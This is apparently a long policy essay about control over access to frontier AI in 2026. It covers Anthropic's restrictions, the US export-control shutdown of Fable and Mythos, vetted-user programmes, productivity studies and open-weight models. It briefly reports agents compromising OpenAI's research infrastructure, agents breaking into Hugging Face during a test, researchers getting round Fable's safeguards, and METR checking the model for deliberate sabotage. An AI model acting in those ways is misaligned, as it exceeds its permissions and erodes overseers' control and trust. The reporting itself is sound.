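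Anthropic apologised and reversed the secrecy the day after the launch. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because people can probe them for weaknesses. Anthropic said a hidden safeguard could be narrower and ready sooner, with few false alarms. It now visibly sends flagged requests to a weaker model, as it does for biology. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction entirely. *Open platforms beat power plays*, a commentary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also favours dropping it and compares it to Microsoft forbidding anyone to write competing software with its tools.

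Hidden changes weaken users more than visible ones. The earlier formula for the operator's margin holds only if users notice when their terms get worse. A researcher who got a poor answer from Fable might have blamed the question or thought the problem was too hard for any model. The protest succeeded partly because Anthropic had disclosed the policy, though researchers got only an honest notice and not the model's full help.

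Anthropic has since gone further in one respect by deliberately limiting Fable 5.2's improvement in a few skills that could speed up frontier AI development, according to *AI providers have already used their control over access* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an article under ChatGPT's byline. In November 2026, the independent evaluator METR tested whether the model secretly sabotaged such research. The model often refused, but METR found no meaningful sign that it did poor work on purpose. However, METR's methods could have missed subtle cases.

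### Models for vetted users

In April 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Mythos Preview was too dangerous to release to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It offered the model to 12 American technology and finance companies through Project Glasswing, so they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. OpenAI has a cybersecurity programme for vetted users called Daybreak. When it announced GPT-5.6, OpenAI said that giving users different levels of access protects useful defensive work without making the most sensitive abilities available to everyone.

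The US government soon became involved in choosing Anthropic's partners. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic consulted security agencies as it added about 40 American software companies to Glasswing. The administration later approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, and Anthropic then added about 50 more. Officials suspected that one, a South Korean telecoms company, had ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that the government asked Anthropic to cut off a global telecoms company and that Anthropic quickly did so. The company named in press reports denied any link to China.

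Companies outside Glasswing still benefit when a member repairs software they also use. But they can't search their own systems with the model, and Anthropic and American officials decide whether they can join.

### Three days of Fable

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to vetted partners. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and heard no objection.

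Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that the company's researchers had found a way round some of the safeguards on Anthropic's model Fable. At about 1 p.m. the next day, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable and another model, Mythos. Anthropic argued that the finding was minor and kept both models running.

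At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying it needed a licence before it could export or transfer two of its AI models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). Lutnick warned of civil and criminal penalties. By about 10 p.m., Anthropic had switched off both models for everyone in the world, including Americans, whom the order didn't mention.

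### Why a nationality rule shut out everyone

The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, so Anthropic could not comply just by blocking internet addresses outside the country. Under the "deemed export" rule in American export law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national in Chicago counts as sending it to that person's home country. The rule also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees.

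The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Even a passport check might not have been enough. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the definition of a foreign person excludes lawful US residents, so Anthropic would also have needed to know users' immigration status.

Business customers made the problem harder. The key on the Toronto firm's requests identifies the firm but not the person who uploaded the report. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that a company could break the rule indirectly if its internal tools automatically sent a foreign employee's work to a restricted model. Anthropic would have had to check the staff and customers of the businesses it served, as well as its own accounts.

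On 12 June, a rule about foreigners also affected American users because better identity checks were not in place. The disruption to the government's own citizens may have given officials a reason to settle quickly. Better checks could have spared those users, but they would also make it easier for an operator, or a government with power over it, to exclude a particular group in future.

### The case for the order and the case against it

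The government's stated concern was that foreign military intelligence could obtain the models. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick named China and Russia. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the weakness in Fable or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that officials called the controls a last resort. A person familiar with the matter told Albergotti that the White House also suspected a China-linked group of using Mythos. Anthropic said officials hadn't raised this when they discussed the order.

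Anthropic replied the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It said that other public models could do what Amazon's researchers had made Fable do, and that applying this standard to every company would stop almost all new releases. It accepted that government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. Anthropic had a large commercial stake in this argument, but two outside security experts, Katie Moussouris and Alex Stamos, also thought Amazon's findings didn't justify the government's response. Both had examined the findings or an analysis of them.

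Officials could reasonably worry about what else people might get out of a model that Anthropic had called dangerous without safeguards, but they published no assessment that outsiders could check. The order's scope is harder to defend, because the order cited a rule about military intelligence in a specific set of countries but applied it to people from other countries, including Canada, Germany and Japan.

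Lawyers also questioned whether using Fable counts as an export. Users receive the model's answers but never its parameters or code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the Commerce Department did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department didn't already have it.

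The government's best reply may be that distillation can give a foreign laboratory some of what it would gain from having the model. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of distillation. *Harvard Law Review* finds the argument weak because the deemed-export rule exempts object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a determined engineer can reconstruct something like the original code from it. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, was more sympathetic and found the order's legal framework at least plausible.

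Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later.

The government and Anthropic were already in a separate dispute. Earlier in the year the company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The administration told federal agencies to stop using Claude and declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic went to court. Sacks denied that this dispute had anything to do with the order.

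### How Fable came back

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed selected American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. There were over 100 of them, including federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that Lutnick listed them in an annex to a letter and that they could let their foreign employees use the model. The version with fewer safeguards therefore returned first, while Fable's ordinary users still had no access. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July.

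Anthropic made several concessions. It agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on how it releases future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that the company would give officials early access to its most capable models, assign staff to help test them, and set aside computing power for government research. Anthropic also trained a new classifier to block what Amazon's researchers had done.

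The government dropped the licence requirement but gave up little else. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Lutnick reserved the right to restore the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic didn't keep its commitments. Anthropic didn't accept that Fable had posed a special danger, but it changed the product and its release process.

Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would block more of users' harmless requests during ordinary programming. *Fable's Return and Fallout* records complaints that the model had got worse since its first release and now blocked basic biology questions. Anthropic promised to reduce the false alarms, and Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that the company adjusted the safeguards in September.

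During the shutdown, the Toronto firm could still have used Opus 4.8, since the order covered only Fable and Mythos. But it would have had to change its software and check that the summaries were still accurate. It also could not know whether Fable would be gone for a day or a year. Some European politicians called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and argued that Europe needed its own.

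### OpenAI's approved customers

OpenAI also negotiated with the government that month. On 26 June, the day some organisations regained access to Mythos, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol, its most capable model, but limited it to about 20 companies at the administration's request. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) quotes a source saying officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

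*OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) describes how OpenAI sent customers' names to the government and received feedback on them. OpenAI didn't publish the names. It called the arrangement a short-term step and said this shouldn't become the default, because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending computer systems. After more tests by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July.

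A White House official denied that OpenAI had needed approval, telling Axios, "No such permission is required or granted" (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). This is formally correct. An executive order that Trump signed on 2 June asks companies to show the government powerful models up to 30 days before release, and rules out compulsory licensing.

But OpenAI had just watched Commerce force a rival's best product off the market. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a congressional committee in July that companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary route. He also confirmed that the letter to Anthropic had gone out without review by other departments. A request from an agency with that power is hard to refuse. Apple similarly removed ICEBlock without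 waiting for a court order.

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called this an informal licensing regime without consistent rules. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes a similar complaint from Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, that officials were deciding "company by company" who got the newest model. Companies outside the 20 had no published criteria to meet and nowhere to appeal. The restriction lasted only 13 days, which limited the harm, but during that time the companies on the list could use a better model than their competitors could buy.

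### Formal powers and voluntary promises

The European Commission has had formal powers over general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026, under the EU's AI Act. It can demand documents, test a model through an API, examine its code, and require a company to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU or have the company withdraw it. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

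A European shutdown could disrupt users as much as the American one, but the Act sets out companies' obligations publicly in advance, and companies can challenge the Commission's decisions in court. Lutnick's letter, by contrast, was private until journalists obtained it. The Act does more to protect people from risky models than to protect their access to models. It doesn't oblige Anthropic or OpenAI to serve any particular European customer, or to keep an old model running for those who rely on it.

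The United States has relied more on promises. On 29 September 2026 Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI in general). *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Their commitments are voluntary and cover internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Audits may well make the companies more careful, but they don't protect customers from another letter like Lutnick's.

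## Who has gained most from access to AI so far?

Despite this control, AI models have reached the public unusually quickly. In April 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argued in *Power to the people* that they were helping ordinary people more than companies or governments. He wrote that technologies such as computers and GPS reached governments or armies first, then companies, then individuals. ChatGPT went straight to the public, and by that April it had 400 million weekly users.

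Karpathy gave three reasons. First, the models of the time had broad but shallow knowledge and made mistakes. A company that already employed lawyers, engineers and marketers would only get a bit better at what it could already do, while a person with one speciality could now write an app or make sense of a contract. Second, companies have more complicated problems, with old software, security rules and legal risks that leave little room for error. Third, large organisations are slow to change.

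The argument held only if money couldn't buy a much better model. "Bill Gates talks to GPT 4o just like you do," Karpathy wrote. Larger models and longer computing time per answer could end that equality, although distillation helped preserve it by making small models nearly as good as large ones. If the gap widened, the children of the rich might have far better AI tutors than other children.

### What money buys in late 2026

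The condition was already in doubt in April 2025, because OpenAI had been selling a $200-a-month plan with a stronger reasoning mode since December 2024. Free users could try GPT-5 when it came out in August 2025, but ChatGPT switched them to a smaller version after a limited number of messages.

Agents have since made money matter much more. An agent is an AI system that uses other software to carry out a task over many steps. A person can read only so many chatbot answers in a day, but can run several agents at once and leave them working overnight. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* describes subscriptions and usage-based prices as letting customers "spend more as they find more value".

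| User | Price | Volume | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free user | Nothing | A small allowance that the operator sets | Public models, often smaller ones |
| Subscriber | $20 a month | A larger allowance | Public models, though Anthropic charged extra for Fable 5 after two weeks |
| Large firm | By the token | As much as it can afford, within rate limits | Public models, and restricted ones if it gets approval |
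| OpenAI researcher | Nothing personally | $2,400 a day at list prices (median, October 2026) | Public and unreleased models |

The last figure comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report subtitled *The jagged frontier*. Over 20 working days, the median researcher's use comes to

20 × $2,400 = $48,000,

or 2,400 times the price of a $20 subscription. Even if a subscription allowed ten times as much use as $20 buys at list prices, the researcher would still have 240 times as much. At the latest Claude Fable prices, $2,400 would pay for 6,000 of the Toronto firm's summaries every day. A company with 100 employees could match this level of use for $4.8 million a month. OpenAI doesn't have to charge itself list prices, so the same work costs it less than it would cost a customer.

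The gap is also recent. According to the investor Tomasz Tunguz, the median OpenAI researcher used $14 of AI a day in late March and more than $600 by mid-August. *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, bases the growth rate in its title on the researchers' recent use, valued at API prices. The heaviest users use as much as $23,000 of AI a day, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

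Heavy use doesn't prove that researchers benefit much. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day. They completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, though researchers may have got better at choosing what to delegate. Some complained of "AI slop". But in a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. OpenAI's staff may be biased towards their own product, but 40% is still a very large share of a team to give up.

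Karpathy's reasons for expecting companies to lag also look weaker in this case. In OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), staff describe agents as excellent at fixing problems with internal research systems, the kind of complicated work that Karpathy thought would hold companies back. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with technical problems saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. An AI laboratory is not a typical company, but it shows what an organisation can do once it has adapted to the tool and has plenty of computing power.

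### Models that outsiders can't use

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published mathematical results from an internal model. Outsiders could check the proofs, and OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. But mathematicians outside the company couldn't give the model their own problems.

Three years earlier, Jeremy Howard of Fast AI had warned about this kind of gap in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), which opposed a plan to license the development of frontier models. Because someone can always use a general-purpose model, like a computer or a pen, to do harm, Howard expected licensing to leave the public with a narrow, filtered service. People inside the companies would keep the full model and could study its internal workings, retrain it for new tasks and use it to build a better one, so their lead would grow.

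There is now some evidence that AI laboratories are speeding up their research with their own models. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude counted as leading a task if it completed most of it from a broad instruction under human supervision, and the estimate relied partly on Claude's own ratings. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration, but it had no controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the most informative evidence.

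Howard was right about the gap but probably wrong about its main cause, since it has opened without the United States introducing compulsory licensing. Companies have held models back for their own commercial and safety reasons, and sometimes after informal pressure from officials.

Staff don't have unlimited access either. In July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. In August, it restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments because of the model's possible hacking abilities. Over the next week, the computing capacity allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the training work that OpenAI analysed. Other models took up about 85% of the lost capacity. An outside customer with only one suitable model couldn't switch to others in this way.

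The company also stands to gain more than its employees do. One OpenAI researcher had "no confidence" that their advantage in coming up with ideas would last. Losing that advantage would weaken a researcher's bargaining power, and researchers who leave the company also lose access to its internal models.

### Call centres and Kenyan shops

Two of the best-known studies of who benefits from AI show how people with the same tool can get very different results. Both used models that are now obsolete, so their numbers are out of date.

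*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) followed 5,172 customer-support workers for a large software firm. The firm introduced an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-3 to different workers at different times, so the study could compare those who had it with those still waiting. The assistant suggested replies during customer chats, which workers could edit or ignore. Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less skilled and less experienced workers improved by 30%, while the best workers got slightly faster but gave slightly worse answers. Workers with two months' experience did as well with the assistant as those with more than six months' experience did without it.

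When the assistant broke down, agents who had used it still performed better than they had before they got it, so they had kept some of what they learned even without access to it. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on wages, so it isn't clear whether the workers shared in the gains. If the assistant taught beginners the best agents' methods, it may even have made the best agents easier to replace.

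AI advice had a much less equal effect on businesses in Kenya. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) recruited 640 entrepreneurs through Facebook, with businesses ranging from poultry farms to fast-food outlets. The researchers randomly gave some of them free, unlimited access to a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp and the rest a standard business guide.

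*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* found that an AI adviser had no clear average effect on entrepreneurs' revenue and profits. Entrepreneurs who had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with the adviser, while those who had been doing well did about 15% better, although the evidence for that gain was weak. The 2024 draft suggested that struggling entrepreneurs had asked about harder problems. The published version instead attributes the difference to which pieces of advice people chose to follow.

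The support agents received suggestions for each reply to a customer, while the entrepreneurs received general advice and had to judge whether it suited their business. That difference may explain why AI narrowed the gap among the agents but widened it among the entrepreneurs. Giving everyone the same model doesn't guarantee that they benefit equally, which is a problem for Karpathy's argument. Newer models may give struggling entrepreneurs better advice, but the entrepreneurs would still have to choose what to act on.

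### Much more code, slightly more software

Programming offers more recent evidence. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with someone who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, to avoid comparing adopters with people who might have been using AI privately.

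The study covered three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as a developer types, interactive agents write code alongside the developer, and autonomous agents work on a task alone. The table shows the combined effect as developers added each generation. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a finished version of a program.

| Tools in use | Increase in commits |
|---|---|
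| Autocomplete | 40% |
| Autocomplete and interactive agents | 140% |
| All three | 180% |

The number of projects people worked on rose by only 50%, and releases rose by 30%. Comparing 180% with 30% overstates the drop-off a little. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article for MIT's business school, that the researchers didn't calculate an effect on releases for autonomous agents, which can't release software directly. It is therefore fairer to compare 140% more commits with 30% more releases.

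Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that people still have to do, such as reviewing code and preparing it for release. Their model treats each stage as a combination of what comes from the stage before and new human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for human effort. Suppose, for illustration, that code X and review H matter equally at one stage and both start at 1. Output is then

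Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

If the amount of code doubles but review stays the same, output rises by 21%. If code grows tenfold, output rises by 26%, and beyond that more code adds almost nothing. Someone who wants to get much more out of AI therefore needs more reviewers, or AI that can review the code.

The effects on coding were larger for less active developers, which fits Karpathy's view that AI helps people do things they couldn't do easily before. But these developers didn't necessarily find an audience. In four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, the number of new apps grew moderately, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise, and more of them failed to attract even a modest audience. These apps may have been poor, or people may not have found them yet. Many of the benefits may come from software that people or companies made only for their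 own use, which the study couldn't measure.

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) counted 16.46 million public commits credited to an AI tool in September 2026, 19.8 times as many as a year earlier. Anthropic's Claude Code accounted for 87% of them, although such a count favours tools that add a credit automatically. The figures don't show how much more usable software was produced, but they suggest that many new producers depend on one operator.

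### Smaller companies and new founders

Generative AI has also made it easier to start a business alone. According to *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (2026), it has increased the number of ventures with a single founder, but most of the top ventures still come from teams. Similarly, with apps, far more people became able to make them, but success didn't spread as widely.

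Among existing startups, owners' gains came partly at the expense of junior staff. *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* (Gupta, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compared American startups by how much of the work they did before ChatGPT's release could be done by AI. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Generative AI is changing how startups scale* puts the sample at nearly 95,000 companies founded between 2018 and 2021. The companies with the most such work cut jobs within two quarters of the release, mainly in junior and implementation roles. They also became more productive, grew faster and moved through funding rounds more quickly.

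The people who lost those jobs spent longer unemployed and moved to lower-paid work. Investors also began making smaller, more frequent investments, which helped new companies form, and those companies made up for the jobs older ones had cut. Total employment can therefore stay level while junior workers lose and founders and investors gain. The first job cuts came when ChatGPT was much weaker than it is today, so they are better evidence of who had bargaining power than of how many jobs current models might replace.

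Kim and Koning's *AI-Native Firms* (2026) found that startups built around AI had flatter hierarchies but similar valuations, which implies more value per employee. Valuations reflect investors' expectations, though, and some of these companies may not meet them. Many scale up by building AI into their products, so their future costs may depend on what a model's operator charges.

These newer studies cover programmers and startups, so they are a poor guide to how shopkeepers in Nairobi are doing with current models. The Kenyan results suggest that cheap access alone may not be enough.

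### Leicht's forecast

Access to AI may become less equal. In *Cut Off* (2026), the policy writer Anton Leicht predicted that access to frontier AI would become scarce and selective for three connected reasons.

Security is the first reason to restrict access to AI models, and it led Anthropic to limit Mythos Preview to selected companies. Distillation adds a commercial reason, since a company can't easily recover the cost of a model if a competitor copies its abilities within six months. Leicht therefore expected more identity checks and more restrictions based on customers' location.

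Computing power is also scarce. Microsoft could sell another copy of Windows at almost no extra cost, but every extra answer from an AI model uses chips that could serve someone else. An operator short of chips has less reason to seek a new customer or even a new country. This fits Anthropic's explanation that it cut off Windsurf partly to save capacity for lasting customers.

Governments that start controlling access for security reasons may later use that control for other purposes. Leicht thought the United States might one day treat access to frontier models as a bargaining chip in trade talks. A new model might go first to American security agencies, then to trusted American companies, then to customers who passed strict checks. Most people would get it months later, perhaps only through limited products and without enough computing power to use it well.

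This was partly right. In June 2026, officials helped decide which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. But the public got GPT-5.6 Sol after 13 days, far sooner than the months Leicht had predicted. Leicht also argued that frontier models were getting more expensive, yet Anthropic charges 20% less per token for Fable 5.2 than it did for Fable 5. Bills may not fall, since agents use so many tokens, but the lower price weakens the case that frontier models are becoming steadily scarcer.

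Operators can also give access away. OpenAI is offering 100,000 academic researchers free use of ChatGPT's most advanced models. This will help people who couldn't afford them, although OpenAI chooses who qualifies.

### Does it help to get last year's model cheaply?

A common reply to Leicht is that today's best model will soon be cheap for everybody, and there is a good deal of truth in this. In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek put its V4 model only three to six months behind the frontier, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. Someone who wants a lease explained or a family budget checked loses little by waiting, and the help is just as useful to them if a billionaire has a better model.

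Waiting costs more when users compete. Leicht points out that next year's low price for this year's model doesn't make next year's best model any cheaper. Suppose two firms bid for the same contracts, and AI determines the quality of their bids. If their bids have strengths x and y, the first firm's chance of winning could be

x ÷ (x + y).

Two firms bidding for the same contract, each with a strength of 10, have an even chance of winning. If the second gets a new model that doubles its strength, the first firm's chance falls to 33%. A year later the first firm gets the same model, but by then its rival has doubled its strength again. The first firm's bids are now twice as good as before, but it still wins only a third of the time. Clients gain because both firms make better bids.

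A shorter delay helps a lot in this example. If the first firm catches up after three months and stays equal for the rest of the year, it wins about 46% of the year's contracts, assuming they come up evenly. But some contests happen only once. If attackers get a powerful hacking model first, a company can lose its data before the defensive version arrives, and catching up later won't recover it.

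Most competition also depends on factors such as reputation, location and existing customers, so a slightly weaker model won't usually ruin a business. The disadvantage is greatest for companies whose AI products compete with the laboratories' own. Zach Mink, writing for The Rundown AI, notes that early access gives a laboratory time to develop new ways of working before anyone else has the model, and large computing budgets let it use those methods at scale. A startup selling a coding assistant may have to pay OpenAI's list prices for a model that OpenAI's own staff used first. Meanwhile, OpenAI sells a competing assistant and is already testing the next model.

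## Can users of AI models leave if they are treated badly?

Anyone can cancel an AI subscription in a minute, and a business can sometimes swap one model for another by changing a few lines of code. How much this protects them depends on their alternatives. An unhappy Anthropic customer could move to another company's closed model, pay someone to host an open-weight model, or run one on their own computers.

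### Moving to a rival

The leading closed models are good substitutes for one another. *The Epoch Brief* reported in October that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's general index of ability, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). A customer who dislikes Anthropic's prices or rules can therefore switch to a Google or OpenAI model that is about as good.

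A customer who switches operators is still renting, and the new operator has the same powers as the old one. American operators also answer to the same government. In June 2026, officials got OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 Sol while Anthropic's Fable was still unavailable, so for several days most customers could get neither company's newest model. Tech Brew's *Anthropic's top models are back* reports critics' warnings that such controls could drive companies to Chinese models.

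Rival AI companies may also share a host. Amazon has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI, and it sells Claude through its cloud service Bedrock. It added OpenAI's models to Bedrock a day after Microsoft's exclusive rights to distribute them ended, according to The Decoder. A Bedrock customer can now switch between Claude and OpenAI's models without opening a new account, but Amazon still hosts both.

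### Paying someone to host an open model

Once a developer has released a model's parameters, other companies can host it and compete on price. A customer who is unhappy with one host can take the same model to another, much as a web publisher with a domain name can change hosts. In the earlier formula, the alternative is as good as the original and switching is easy, so the host has little room to treat customers badly before they leave. The developer also can no longer change or withdraw the version people are using, which *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes as a benefit.

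In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reports that the company turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese firm Z.ai, after a commercial frontier model refused to help. Open models can refuse too, but people who have the parameters can often train the refusals away, which also makes the models easier to misuse.

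Other hosts can also help when a developer runs short of computers. The Chinese company Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled its Kimi K3 model in July. It had already promised to release the parameters, which would let others serve the customers it couldn't (Krywko, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models*).

Customers still depend on their host, which can read their requests, and on the cloud companies behind it. The licence may also limit their choice of host. Amazon released the open-weight model Ergo on 1 December 2026, but The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) notes that a company with more than $20 million in annual revenue needs a separate agreement with Amazon before it can sell access to the model. Amazon can therefore decide which of its large cloud rivals may offer Ergo.

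### How far behind are open models?

The simplest way to measure the lag is to take an open model's score on a set of tests and find the first date on which a public closed model did as well. Raschka (2026) did this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. The developers of closed models may have reached both scores earlier with models they kept private.

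Epoch AI estimated that open models lagged closed ones by an average of four months from January to May 2026, using a generous standard for catching up. For each day, it compared the best open model with past closed ones, recalculating their scores many times from random samples of the test results to allow for uncertainty. It counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. When the open model's main score had to be higher, the average lag was six months.

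The choice of tests matters even more. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 sets of tests and found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to do well on tests they have seen, so the private tests probably better predict how well a model will do a customer's own work.

Open models are further behind in cybersecurity than you would expect from Kimi's general score. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the closed frontier in October. AISI had earlier found GLM-5.2 about four months behind on short hacking tasks and nearly seven months behind on a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours. AISI based the second estimate on fewer tests, but Amazon's results, discussed below, also show a wider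 gap on long tasks.

### Five hundred gigabytes

Someone who runs a model on their own machine has a working copy that no operator can monitor or switch off. The main obstacle is memory. To save space, people often round each parameter to 4 bits, at some cost in accuracy. A byte is 8 bits, so a model with a trillion parameters needs

1,000,000,000,000 × 4 ÷ 8 = 500,000,000,000 bytes,

or 500 gigabytes, before it has any working space for the text it is processing. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters and needs 550 gigabytes. It uses only about 55 billion of them for each token, which makes it faster, but the selection keeps changing, so the machine has to keep them all ready. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, according to Shen (2026), in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, and needs 1,400 gigabytes.

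The prices below are rough figures from 2025. Memory prices began rising steeply late that year, so these machines may well cost more now.

| Machine | Memory | Price | Can it hold a trillion parameters at 4 bits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary laptop | 16 GB | $1,000 | No |
| High-end laptop | 128 GB | $5,000 | No |
| Apple's largest desktop | 512 GB | $9,500 | Barely, with almost no working space |
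| Server with eight Nvidia H200 chips | 1,128 GB | $300,000 or more | Yes |

Smaller models can run on laptops. Google's Gemma 4 31B, released in April 2026, has 31 billion parameters and needs 15.5 gigabytes of memory, so a laptop with 32 gigabytes can run it. The model is good enough for many everyday jobs, but it is far smaller than the ones in the lag estimates.

A company can afford the server but may not have enough work to keep it busy. Amazon (2026) puts the average cost of a task in its own coding test at $1.41 with Ergo. For $300,000, a company could buy about 213,000 such tasks, or 194 a day for three years, without paying for electricity or staff to run a server. A company with less work than that would buy the server only if it valued privacy or independence enough to pay extra for them, as Selwyn's computer buyers did in the 1960s.

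Owners also depend on whoever makes the next chip and the next model. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, so buyers elsewhere have had little of it. Chips keep working after purchase, but a downloaded model falls a day further behind every day. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its parameters on 4 November. A firm that used it for a year without upgrading would end up 429 days (about 14 months) behind.

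### Is this time-sharing again?

In a talk in June 2025, Karpathy compared today's AI services with the shared computers of the 1960s. As *What's Software 3.0?* (2025) summarises it, the machines are expensive and sit in the cloud, so people take turns on them through simple devices. The comparison raises the possibility that people will one day own their models, as they came to own computers.

The price of a given level of ability is falling fast. AISI compared pairs of models on hacking tasks that both models in the pair solved every time. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, while GLM-5.2, released four months later, cost $6.12. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro did the same work for $0.28 five months later. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, which may not reflect what the models cost to run.

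But the best open models have also been getting bigger. Llama 3.1, a leading open model of 2024, had 405 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has nearly seven times as many. In the 1970s, by contrast, MITS could build a computer around a chip it bought for $75.

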